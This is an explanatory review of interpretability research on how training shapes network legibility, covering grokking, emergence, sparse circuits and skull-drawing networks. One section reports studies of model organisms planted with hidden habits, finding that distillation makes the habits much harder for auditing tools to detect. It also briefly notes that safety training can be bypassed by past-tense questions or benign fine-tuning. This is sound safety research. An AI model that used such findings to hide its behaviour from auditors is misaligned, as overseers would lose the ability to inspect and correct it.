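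cos(w_k(a + b − c)), where w_k = 2πk/113

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine is at its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is too high by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other four values give that wrong answer cosines of −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If all five values count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right one totals 5.

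This may have been the most complete explanation yet of how a trained transformer performs a task. It matched the network's outputs and also passed intervention tests. Removing the five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's computation was making its performance slightly worse.

Nanda and colleagues then used two measures to look for the unfinished circuit in earlier checkpoints. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it is low when the network relies on memorised answers and high when it relies on the circuit.

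| Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 (memorisation) | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

The circuit grew for about 8,000 epochs without any visible improvement in the network's results on new pairs, and it was largely in place before those results jumped. At the jump, weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had interfered with the circuit's output and required larger weights. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure, and there was no delay when they had enough training data.

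Networks that learn this task may not all learn the same circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce different circuits, and that plain layered networks use many more frequencies than transformers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some candidates a head start. The useful measure of progress can also depend on the task. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that one property of a network's frequencies tracked progress on addition and a different one did so on multiplication.

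This is limited evidence about large language models, which usually see most of their data only once or a few times and train on a vast range of tasks. Barez and colleagues say nobody has shown that the numerical findings from grokking carry over to these models.

### Are the jumps real?

Some sudden improvements are artefacts of the scoring. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit answer, and its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 per cent. If the digits are independent, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent. Counting only perfect answers therefore makes steady progress look like the sudden appearance of an ability. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring and similar metrics explained many reports of abilities emerging suddenly as models grew.

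Barez and colleagues accept this for only some cases. Sharp changes also appear in continuous measures, including the loss on individual examples. The averaged loss can hide these changes because a model learns different things at different times, and many small steps add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) grouped training examples by how their losses moved, and found groups that a model learned abruptly while the overall curve showed no sudden change. Another team followed a million individual tokens through five training runs and saw sudden changes recur at consistent points.

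In the grokking example, accuracy on new pairs jumped, but the circuit behind it grew gradually. Whether a model changed suddenly therefore depends on whether the question is about its accuracy or its circuit.

### When history corrects the picture

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of image, such as a particular breed of dog. In 2021, Leavitt and Morcos found that this selectivity damaged performance. It had been natural to suppose that networks depended on these neurons, which appeal to interpretability researchers because each seems to have a single clear meaning.

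Ranadive and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked class selectivity through the training of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. In the earlier layers, it then fell quickly over the next three to five epochs and settled at a lower level. They conclude that class-selective neurons are remnants of early training.

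Leavitt and Morcos had already found that the neurons were unhelpful. The training history suggested why a trained network would contain them at all. This explanation is most convincing for the earlier layers, where selectivity clearly declined; other layers behaved differently. Still, counting neurons with clear meanings can be a misleading way to measure legibility, because a neuron can be perfectly readable and have little to do with why the model works.

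The other case concerns grammar in language models that learn by filling in words hidden from a sentence. After training, some of their attention heads connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its subject, and the models do well on tests of grammar. It is hard to tell from the final checkpoint alone whether the attention pattern helped produce the grammatical ability or is a by-product of it.

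In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen and colleagues studied whether the attention pattern or the grammatical ability appeared first. As Barez and colleagues summarise it, the pattern appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, and scores on a grammar test improved afterwards. The pattern therefore wasn't a by-product of that improvement, but the two could still have had a common cause. To test this, Chen and colleagues suppressed the pattern during training, and the grammatical ability arrived later than before. As in the experiment with the modified keys, delaying the mechanism also delayed the ability. This is good evidence that the pattern contributes to learning grammar, though a penalty strong enough to suppress it could also disturb other things.

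### Predict, intervene, design

Biderman and colleagues want work like this to become the core of a science of AI. Their three signs of progress are, from easiest to hardest, prediction, intervention and design.

Scaling laws, which are curves fitted to smaller training runs, forecast a large model's final loss reasonably well, and companies use them to notice when a run has gone off course. Particular behaviours are much harder to predict. In 2023, Biderman and others posed the problem of predicting, before a large model has finished training, which passages it will memorise. Partly trained checkpoints of the same model gave better forecasts than smaller, fully trained models, but these were still not reliable enough, and the problem remains open.

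To learn when an intervention will matter, researchers can start several training runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing in each. Frankle and colleagues did this in 2020, varying only the random noise in training. Runs that split off early could end up at quite different solutions, while runs that split off later tended to reach solutions connected by a straight path of low loss. In another study, poor-quality data did permanent damage early in training but not later. Both results suggest that the early part of a run deserves the most attention, even though there is the least to see then.

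Designing a network to behave in a chosen way is the most distant goal. Biderman and colleagues imagine someone who wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportions as American labour statistics. Matching the training images to those statistics does not produce this result, and no known training method does.

The results on induction heads, grokking and grammar partly meet this standard. Their interventions support causal claims that observation alone could not, but the researchers used them to test explanations, not to steer a training run away from problems. Barez and colleagues describe steering as something that would involve monitoring a quantity, deciding beforehand what range is acceptable, intervening when it leaves that range, and checking that the fix has lasted. No published system does all of this at scale.

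According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective. Researchers derive a measure from the finished mechanism, then apply that measure to earlier checkpoints. The local learning coefficient, a more general measure of how tightly the data constrain a solution, has so far had the same limitation.

In the grokking study, restricted and excluded loss gave thousands of epochs of warning, but calculating them requires knowing the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They also recorded two measures that anyone could have used during the run. The first, how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, whichever those turned out to be, rose sharply only in the cleanup phase, when accuracy on new pairs was rising anyway. The second, the total size of the weights, started to fall earlier, but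 one can't tell from shrinking weights what is forming, or whether anything is. Nanda and colleagues say they could not have predicted when the jump in accuracy would come.

In a fair test, researchers would choose the measure and the alarm threshold before training starts, and count false alarms as well as successes. Retrospective studies mostly start from runs in which something interesting happened, so they provide little evidence of how often the same signal appears without anything following.

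Researchers have made a few genuine forecasts about training. One theory of grokking holds that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and that weight decay favours whichever produces its outputs with smaller weights. The theory predicted that a network that had already grokked could go back to memorising if it was trained further on a small enough set of examples, and experiments confirmed this. For language models, Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By measuring the size of this shift, they could use small models to predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. That range gives little warning, because each new generation of models may use far more than four times the computing power of the last.

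Biderman and colleagues discuss several objections from people who doubt that the programme is worthwhile. Some engineers think that experiments, benchmarks and repairs are enough, since systems keep improving without a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that systems are improving, but reply that what works at one scale often gives little guidance at the next. Others think that AI systems should do the research themselves, and that it doesn't matter whether people can follow the results as long as the models get better. This would do little to help people understand models, because it would leave them with two black boxes, the model and the process that discovered how to make it.

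A more serious objection is that networks are too complicated for any useful theory. Simon and colleagues respond that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, which is more access than scientists have to most complex systems, and that physicists can describe a gas without tracking every molecule. They expect a theory of training that describes averages and leaves out most of the detail. The success of scaling laws suggests that such a theory is possible. But it might not help a regulator find out whether a particular model has learned to deceive people, because that is a question about a detail.

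The strongest practical objection comes from people who work on safety. They argue that companies are releasing models now, so it makes no sense to wait for a theory before reducing the harm those models do. Biderman and colleagues agree that stopgaps are often necessary, but point out that they fail easily. Safety training can fail when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data, or even when a user puts a forbidden question in the past tense. On present evidence, the objectors are right about what a company should do with a model it is about to release, because nobody can yet offer a reliable forecast. It is still worth looking for one, particularly if harmful behaviour is much harder to remove after training than to prevent.

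## Can two models behave alike but differ in how readable they are?

If two models do different things, one may be easier to read because its task is easier. A fairer test of whether training affects legibility compares models that behave alike but were trained differently. The two hand-built networks for AND had matching outputs and different mechanisms, but neither was much easier to read than the other. Trained models might differ more in readability.

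### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on its entire range of inputs, which nobody could display for a language model.

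Each hidden neuron also has an activation at every pixel, so its activations can be plotted as a picture in the same way. One neuron might be bright on the left and dark on the right, while another shows a ring around the centre. Viewed layer by layer, these pictures show how the network builds the skull.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents. The software then made a new generation by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users could publish a picture for others to continue from, and they often followed whatever looked interesting instead of working towards a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network by gradient descent to copy the finished skull, starting from random weights and taking 100,000 steps. The two pictures look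 identical.

The networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the copy, symmetry seems to appear only at the output layer, and many neurons show intricate patterns that look nothing like a skull.

Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the information behind a single concept sits in several disconnected pieces. For a one-dimensional example, suppose a network should draw two eyes, at x = −2 and x = 2. Let bump(z) = ReLU(1 − |z|), which is 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. Either of these formulas draws the eyes:

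brightness = bump(|x| − 2)

brightness = bump(x + 2) + bump(x − 2)

The two formulas give the same output for every x. But in the first, a single number sets the position of both eyes, so changing it from 2 to 3 moves them apart symmetrically. The second stores the same distance twice, so changing one of the numbers moves only one eye.

A representation is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. Suppose a network should output E + M, where E is a picture of the eyes and M is a picture of the mouth. It has two neurons, u = E + 2M and v = M, and it correctly outputs u − v = E + M. Raising the weight on u from 1 to 1.5 changes the output to 1.5E + 2M, so the mouth gets brighter along with the eyes.

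Kumar and colleagues tested for both problems by varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In an evolved picture of an apple, one weight swung the stem from side to side. In the copies, changing a single weight mostly distorted the picture. A weight that changed the size of the copied apple also altered its stem, and another changed the colours of the stem and the background together.

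The evolved networks do far better on the intervention test of legibility. Someone who knows that a weight opens the mouth can predict what changing it will do, but the copy's weights seem to have no such short descriptions. The evidence is visual, though, and the researchers did not score the difference. They chose the published examples, trying to show both networks at their best, and released all the others with their code.

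One objection is that single weights may be the wrong thing to vary. In the entangled example, the combination 1.5u − 2v = 1.5E + M brightens the eyes and leaves the mouth alone, so the copied skull might also be orderly under the right combinations. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redescribed each of the copy's layers using the directions along which the activations varied most. The resulting pictures were slightly more organised but still much less tidy than the evolved network's. When the researchers varied random combinations of weights, the evolved picture again changed sensibly while the copy became distorted.

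The random combinations show that a typical change does much less damage to the evolved network than to the copy. This is because if an early neuron computes something symmetrical, any later neuron that depends only on it will be symmetrical too, whatever the weights in between. But random combinations can't rule out a readable description of the copy. A random change to the weights on u and v will almost always alter the mouth, even though there is a change that leaves it alone.

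### Taste, growth and spare connections

Kumar and colleagues hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce fractured, entangled representations, and that large models may contain many of them. The skull example makes this plausible, but the two networks differed in much more than whether their training had a fixed objective.

People chose the evolved network's ancestors, and people like symmetry. Their choices may also have favoured networks that do well on this particular test, which varies a weight by hand. Picbreeder creates new pictures in nearly the same way, by randomly changing weights, so a lineage continues only if some of those changes produce a picture someone wants to keep. Over many generations, users would tend to keep networks whose weights did sensible things when changed, whereas the copy's loss depended only on the final picture. Kumar and colleagues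 make a related point when they link Picbreeder's results to evolvability, the capacity to produce useful variations. If this is the cause, it may be possible to get legible weights by selecting for them, which is encouraging, but we would learn less from it about fixed objectives in general.

The evolved network also grew from tiny ancestors, while the copy had all its neurons from the start. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps of the skull's ancestry, well before anything resembled a skull, so later additions could build on it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that used the same evolutionary algorithm, including growth, but with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no people involved. The resulting networks had considerably more neurons and connections than the originals, so growth alone doesn't seem to be enough. But the experiment removed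 both human taste and free exploration, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered.

A less obvious difference is that the evolved network had few connections, arranged irregularly. When Kumar and colleagues ran gradient descent on that exact arrangement, all three attempts got stuck. They then rebuilt the evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same computation, and trained the copy in that layered form. The copy could use every connection between neighbouring layers, of which the evolved network used only a small part. This extra freedom might explain some of the copy's disorder. The mixture of unusual activation functions is a less likely cause, because copies that used only ReLU were also disordered.

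Each network also learned just one picture and saw every pixel of it. The task didn't reward the copy for learning what skulls have in common. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, then many more, to see whether it eventually develops a single representation of symmetry. They think it might, or it might just accumulate more fragments.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence from large models is weaker because it does not hold behaviour fixed. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in three trials out of three, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. They infer that it used different procedures for different objects. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but they point out that it could still be fractured internally, like the network that copied the skull perfectly. They are right, so improved answers can't refute the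 hypothesis. Testing it requires comparing the internals of two models that behave alike, and a large model has no evolved counterpart to compare it with.

Two networks can produce the same picture but differ enormously in how well a person can predict the effect of changing them. The confounds above affect the explanation for this difference, but not the narrower finding that it exists.

### Planting one habit in seven ways

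A study of language models comes closer to isolating the effects of training. Safety researchers often test reading tools on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known habit, and count it as a success if a tool finds the habit. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether that success depends on how the model was trained to have the habit.

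The experiments used two base models with about a billion weights each, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, and three harmless habits. The habits were favouring Italian food, bringing up submarines in conversations about the military, and giving false advice about baking cakes, such as to use butter straight from the freezer.

The researchers planted each habit with three kinds of training data: example conversations, documents that mention the habit indirectly, and pairs of answers with one marked as better. Training on such pairs is called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. They used each kind both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text, which makes six methods. For the seventh, they edited the preference data that OLMo's developers had used, then repeated the preference training. This integrated method imitates how a model might pick up a habit by accident. In all, they trained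 61 models.

A model that shows its habit more often might be easier to catch, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the models showed each habit at similar rates. They measured these rates on 435 relevant prompts. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the results were:

| Habit | Before training | After training, across methods |
|---|---|---|
| False cake advice | 3.2% | 23.4 to 30.6% |
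| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2 to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9 to 80.5% |

On unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the habits at most 1 per cent of the time. The researchers also gave a language model ordinary outputs from each model and asked it to guess the habit. It guessed fairly well for the OLMo models that had learned about submarines from documents, so the researchers left all document-trained submarine models out of the main results.

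They then tried four reading tools: the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, activation oracles (reader models like those described earlier) and activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. Here the direction was the average difference between the activations of the trained model and those of the model it started from, and another language model tried to guess the habit from the resulting text. The main tests of the other three tools also relied on differences from the starting model. (Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.)

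Results from all four tools varied widely with the training method, even though the habits were about equally common. The methods' rankings were mostly inconsistent across habits, tools and base models. For example, a method that made the Italian habit easy to find might make the cake habit hard to find. The main exception was the integrated method. Its models were among the least readable for every habit when measured by the oracles and by steering, though the logit lens gave a different result for Italian food.

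Mixing in unrelated text had no consistent effect, although earlier work had found that it made habits harder to detect. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. The source of the training text mattered more. When the researchers replaced existing text about the military with synthetic text, the submarine habit appeared about as often but was generally harder to recover. Shuffling the order of the data changed little, so these differences are probably not just due to chance. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake habit, which the tools recovered poorly.

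### The habit that survives copying

The largest change came from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Szablewski and colleagues trained 96 student models this way, always starting from a different base model than the teacher's. Most of the teachers were the trained models, and the rest showed the habit only because a prompt instructed them to. The students showed the habits about as often as the models they were meant to match.

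Activation oracles identified the habit 41.1 per cent of the time in the original trained models (the teachers), but only 16.3 per cent in their students. Accuracy fell for every habit and both base models, by between 5.3 and 55.0 percentage points. Students of DPO teachers were the hardest to read, at 5.6 per cent, compared with 21.7 per cent for students of teachers trained on documents and 28.9 per cent for those of teachers trained on conversations. The researchers ran the other tools on only some of the students and saw similar trends.

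The students learned by imitating conversations, as some of the original models had, and differed from those models mainly in who had written the conversations. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that purpose-made training text has an unnatural style that leaves a mark on the activations. In their account, a teacher's outputs express the habit in the model's ordinary style, so a student can learn the habit without acquiring the mark. They haven't tested this explanation directly, but it fits the result for synthetic text about the military, where the source of the text also changed what the tools could recover.

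If they are right, a tool may succeed by detecting the mark instead of the mechanism behind the habit. This is more worrying because oracles that examined the Italian-food models without a starting model for reference were about equally accurate for every training method. Large differences appeared only when the oracles examined what training had changed. For this habit at least, readability depended partly on comparing the finished model with its starting model, and an auditor who has only the finished model would get no benefit from that readability.

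Finding a planted habit is also only a small part of reading a model. Detecting a preference for Italian food doesn't explain how the model recognises a question about dinner or why it recommends risotto only some of the time, and it may not help anyone predict the effect of altering a component. A model that an activation oracle fails to read might still be easy to read by another method.

### When the circuit depends on who extracts it

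Comparing whole circuits seems to avoid the problem of looking for a single habit. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared circuits in models that predict the next step of a simple logical proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. For example, given proofs of p and of q, the model must produce the command that proves "p and q". Harder problems combine rules, as in "(p and q) or r".

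The models had eight layers and about 416 million weights. Some were dense, meaning training could use every weight. In the others, training forced 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the weights to be zero. All the models learned first from example proofs and then from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Average accuracy after both stages was about 94 per cent for the dense models and 97 per cent for those with 75 per cent of their weights at zero.

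Sheng and Fu tested whether a dense model and a 75 per cent sparse one used the same circuit by comparing the ten most heavily used attention heads in each. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten that share eight heads contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The models' overlap was 0.666, which seems like good evidence of a shared mechanism.

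However, many heads had tied scores, and the program broke ties by picking the lowest-numbered head. Both models number their heads the same way, so this rule tends to pick the same heads in both. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores had not changed.

The overlap between the two models' groups of connections was 0.163. Whether that is more than chance depends on how chance is defined. Drawing groups at random, with all of them equally likely, gives an overlap of 0.126, and the observed overlap is just significantly higher (p = 0.04). Drawing higher-scoring groups more often gives 0.155, and the difference between that and the observed overlap could easily be due to chance. By the second standard, there is little evidence that these two models share a circuit, but the dense model's overlap with models at the other sparsity levels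 was above chance.

Circuit size, a common stand-in for legibility, was no simpler to compare, because which kind of training gave the smallest circuits depended on how the circuits were found. Sheng and Fu tried three starting points for reinforcement learning: models trained on easy proofs and then harder ones, only on easy proofs, or only on harder proofs. When they extracted the circuit that best preserved correct answers, the easy-then-hard models had the smallest circuits, using 51 per cent of the available components with one set of training data, compared with 72 and 77 per cent for the others. When they instead looked for a small circuit that kept the loss below a limit, the models trained only on harder proofs had the smallest circuits, at every limit they tried. Each ranking was repeatable within its own method, and neither is wrong, because the two methods count different kinds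 of components.

These models also differed in ability. On harder proofs, the models trained on easy proofs and then hard ones scored 68 per cent, while those trained only on easy proofs scored 4 per cent. Differences in their circuits may therefore reflect ability rather than readability.

Behaviour wasn't always well matched between dense and sparse models either. In one pair, the dense model got 53.5 per cent of the "(p and q) or r" problems right and the sparse one got them all. But both were almost perfect on two other kinds of problem, and for these Sheng and Fu tested the extra components, meaning those in the circuit for a harder problem but not in the circuits for its simpler parts. They replaced the activations of these components with average values:

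| Problem | Model | Accuracy | Extra components | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p or q) and r | Dense | 99.0% | 3,463 | 77.0% |
| (p or q) and r | 75% sparse | 99.5% | 3,080 | 94.0% |
| (p and q) and r | Dense | 99.5% | 2,694 | 99.0% |
| (p and q) and r | 75% sparse | 99.5% | 6,675 | 40.5% |

The same intervention had different effects on two models that were equally good at the task. This is evidence that their mechanisms differ, and it does not depend on comparing lists of heads. But the difference does not show that either model is more legible. The sparse model had fewer extra components than its counterpart for one problem and more than twice as many for the other. These counts are weak evidence against the idea that sparsity helps, because they come from a single pair of models and the extraction method put accuracy ahead of small size. Sheng and Fu did not ask anyone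 to read the circuits.

### What can these comparisons say about cause?

The two skull networks show the clearest difference in legibility, but they had almost nothing in common except their output, so they give the least information about what caused the difference. The planted habits allow a stronger causal claim because Szablewski and colleagues decided how each model would learn its habit, and some of their comparisons changed little besides the training text. Their results are hard to explain unless training affects how easily these tools can recover a habit.

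Even there, the researchers had to give different methods different learning rates and amounts of data to make the habits equally common, so each "method" is a combination of choices. Although the habits were equally common, the models may have differed in other ways that a tool could pick up. Different methods usually produce different behaviour under the same training recipe, so matching behaviour usually requires adjusting the recipe.

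Small picture-drawing networks may be the best place to study what makes one network more readable than another, because researchers can check all of their behaviour. They could have people select among networks that never grow, grow a network under gradient descent with no people involved, and separately limit the number of connections. People who didn't know which network they were looking at could then study its neurons and predict what changing a particular weight would do. Their accuracy would measure the difference that Kumar and colleagues show in pictures, and comparing it across the versions would show which factor mattered. Sheng and Fu's results are a good reason to settle the scoring rules before anyone sees the networks.

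## Can a network be built to be readable?

The planted-habit experiments changed how readable a model was as a side effect. Researchers have also tried to make networks readable on purpose, by restricting their form during training. For example, they can give a network so few connections that a person could follow each one, or make it fill in a list of named concepts before it answers. But a restriction also limits what a network can learn, so a more readable model may be less capable.

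### Neurons that compete

In 2022, Elhage and others tried to get cleaner neurons from a new activation function, the softmax linear unit or SoLU. Barez and colleagues give its formula. If u is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, the layer outputs

SoLU(u) = u × softmax(u)

where each neuron's input is multiplied by its own share. The softmax shares add up to 1, and the largest input gets by far the largest share. For inputs of 4, 1 and 1, the shares are about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, so the outputs are 3.64, 0.045 and 0.045. The strongest neuron had four times the input of the others and has eighty times the output. This competition pushes neurons to specialise, and more of them did come to match concepts that people recognise.

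However, the weakly active neurons still held many features each. Transformers usually include layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. Suppose a layer has a thousand neurons with inputs close to 1. Each gets a share of about 0.001, so the outputs are all tiny and the differences between them seem negligible. Layer normalisation enlarges those differences again, so later layers can use the features they carry. Studying only the strongly active neurons would therefore have made the network seem easier to interpret than it was. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network instead of one part of it.

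### Training with almost no connections

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied a much stricter constraint. They trained small transformers on Python code with an ordinary optimiser, but after every step they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero.

Suppose a matrix has four weights, only two of which may be nonzero after each step. They start at 0.90, −0.05, 0 and 0, and the optimiser moves them to 0.91, −0.04, 0.06 and −0.01. The procedure keeps 0.91 and 0.06 and sets the others to zero, so a new connection replaces an old one. This can happen because the optimiser still computes gradients for the weights at zero, which means a removed connection can also return.

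Training starts with no limit on how many weights may be nonzero. The permitted share then falls steadily over the first half of the run, or longer for the largest and sparsest models, which end up with about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. Gao and colleagues also limited nonzero activations, more mildly, to about one in four. The idea is that a neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many others or take part in many unrelated computations.

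The one component left dense was a table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. A person can read this table directly, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens tend to follow which.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to test how readable the models were. Each task is a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python has different syntax for adding to each.

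The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream) gets an on-off switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training data. Gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce the error on the task plus a penalty for each node left on. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, but an on-off switch is flat almost everywhere, so the method uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. The circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

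A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Freezing the nodes in a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on the task.

### A circuit that counts brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

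A harder task is to close a list in Python. A flat list ends with one square bracket and a list inside another list ends with two, so the model has to keep track of how deep it is. Gao and colleagues found that it did this in three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening bracket switches on a detector at that position.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far. The more opening brackets there are, the higher the average, which serves as the model's estimate of depth.
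3. A second attention head compares the average with a threshold and calls for two closing brackets if it is high enough.

An average is an odd way to count, because it also depends on the number of tokens. Suppose the threshold is 0.075. These made-up cases show what should go wrong:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | One |
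| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues tried both tricks on the complete, unpruned model, and both worked. Errors rose as longer lists weakened the depth signal. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This suggests that the dense models count in a similar way, though a different mechanism could have the same weakness.

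Legibility requires this kind of evidence. The researchers derived a description from the model's internals, and that description predicted failures on a kind of input they had not used to derive it. Someone testing the model from outside could have found the same failures, but only if they had thought to try very long lists.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, removing some leftover nodes manually. Each circuit took about a day. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. In the string circuit, some nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

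### Is the small circuit really the model's circuit?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. On two tasks of choosing a pronoun, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only some of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

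Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to produce "when" after a clause about a woman and "is" after one about a man. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten nodes for the sensible version of the task. The model had presumably never learned such a rule, so by removing selected nodes, the method can apparently assemble a behaviour that the whole model doesn't have.

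Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". A circuit can get this right by using the gender of the first name, or by using the opposite of the second name's gender, which works as long as the two names differ in gender. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81 per cent of the time, so it must mostly have used the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced circuits that used the second name and failed completely on these same-gender sentences.

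Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. Drori also froze removed nodes at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using averages may give more faithful circuits, but in Drori's models it left about a hundred nodes for the simple pronoun task. The bracket circuit has better support than most, because its predictions held for the full model. For circuits not tested this way, small size is weak evidence that the description is correct.

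How researchers measure a circuit's size also matters. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image classifier. The circuits for recognising a class of image then had about three and nine times fewer connections, respectively, but slightly more nodes. A typical circuit in the original model used 15 per cent of the nodes, and circuits in the pruned models used between 0.57 and 0.84 percentage points more. The circuits had fewer connections because weights had been removed throughout the network, but a reader would have no fewer parts to understand.

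Gao and colleagues' figure of 16 is a count of connections. Two groups of ten neurons have 100 connections between them in a dense network and about ten in a network where nine weights in ten are zero, so part of the reduction would appear even if the circuits used the same number of neurons. Ten connections are still easier to follow than a hundred. Drori counted nodes and also found smaller circuits on the pronoun tasks, so having fewer connections between the same neurons probably doesn't explain the whole advantage. Zhang's models learned their task with all their weights available and had connections cut only afterwards, so they had no chance to organise themselves around having few connections from the start.

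### Explaining one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe what single weights do across all kinds of text.

For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at those places and wrote up to a hundred candidate rules in the form of short computer programs. One rule, for instance, was that the current word is "import" or "from". To test a rule f, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then everywhere except where it did not:

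recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_not f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀)

L₀ is the loss of the intact model and L_∅ is the loss without the weight. L_f is the loss with the weight kept only where the rule applies, and L_not f is the loss with it kept only elsewhere. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and the inverse at most 0.25. It also had to apply to no more than half of the text, since a rule that always applies would get full recovery without explaining anything about the weight.

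Many rules worked on the text that had inspired them and then failed on new text. The strictest test used ten fresh samples:

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia with 70 million weights (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

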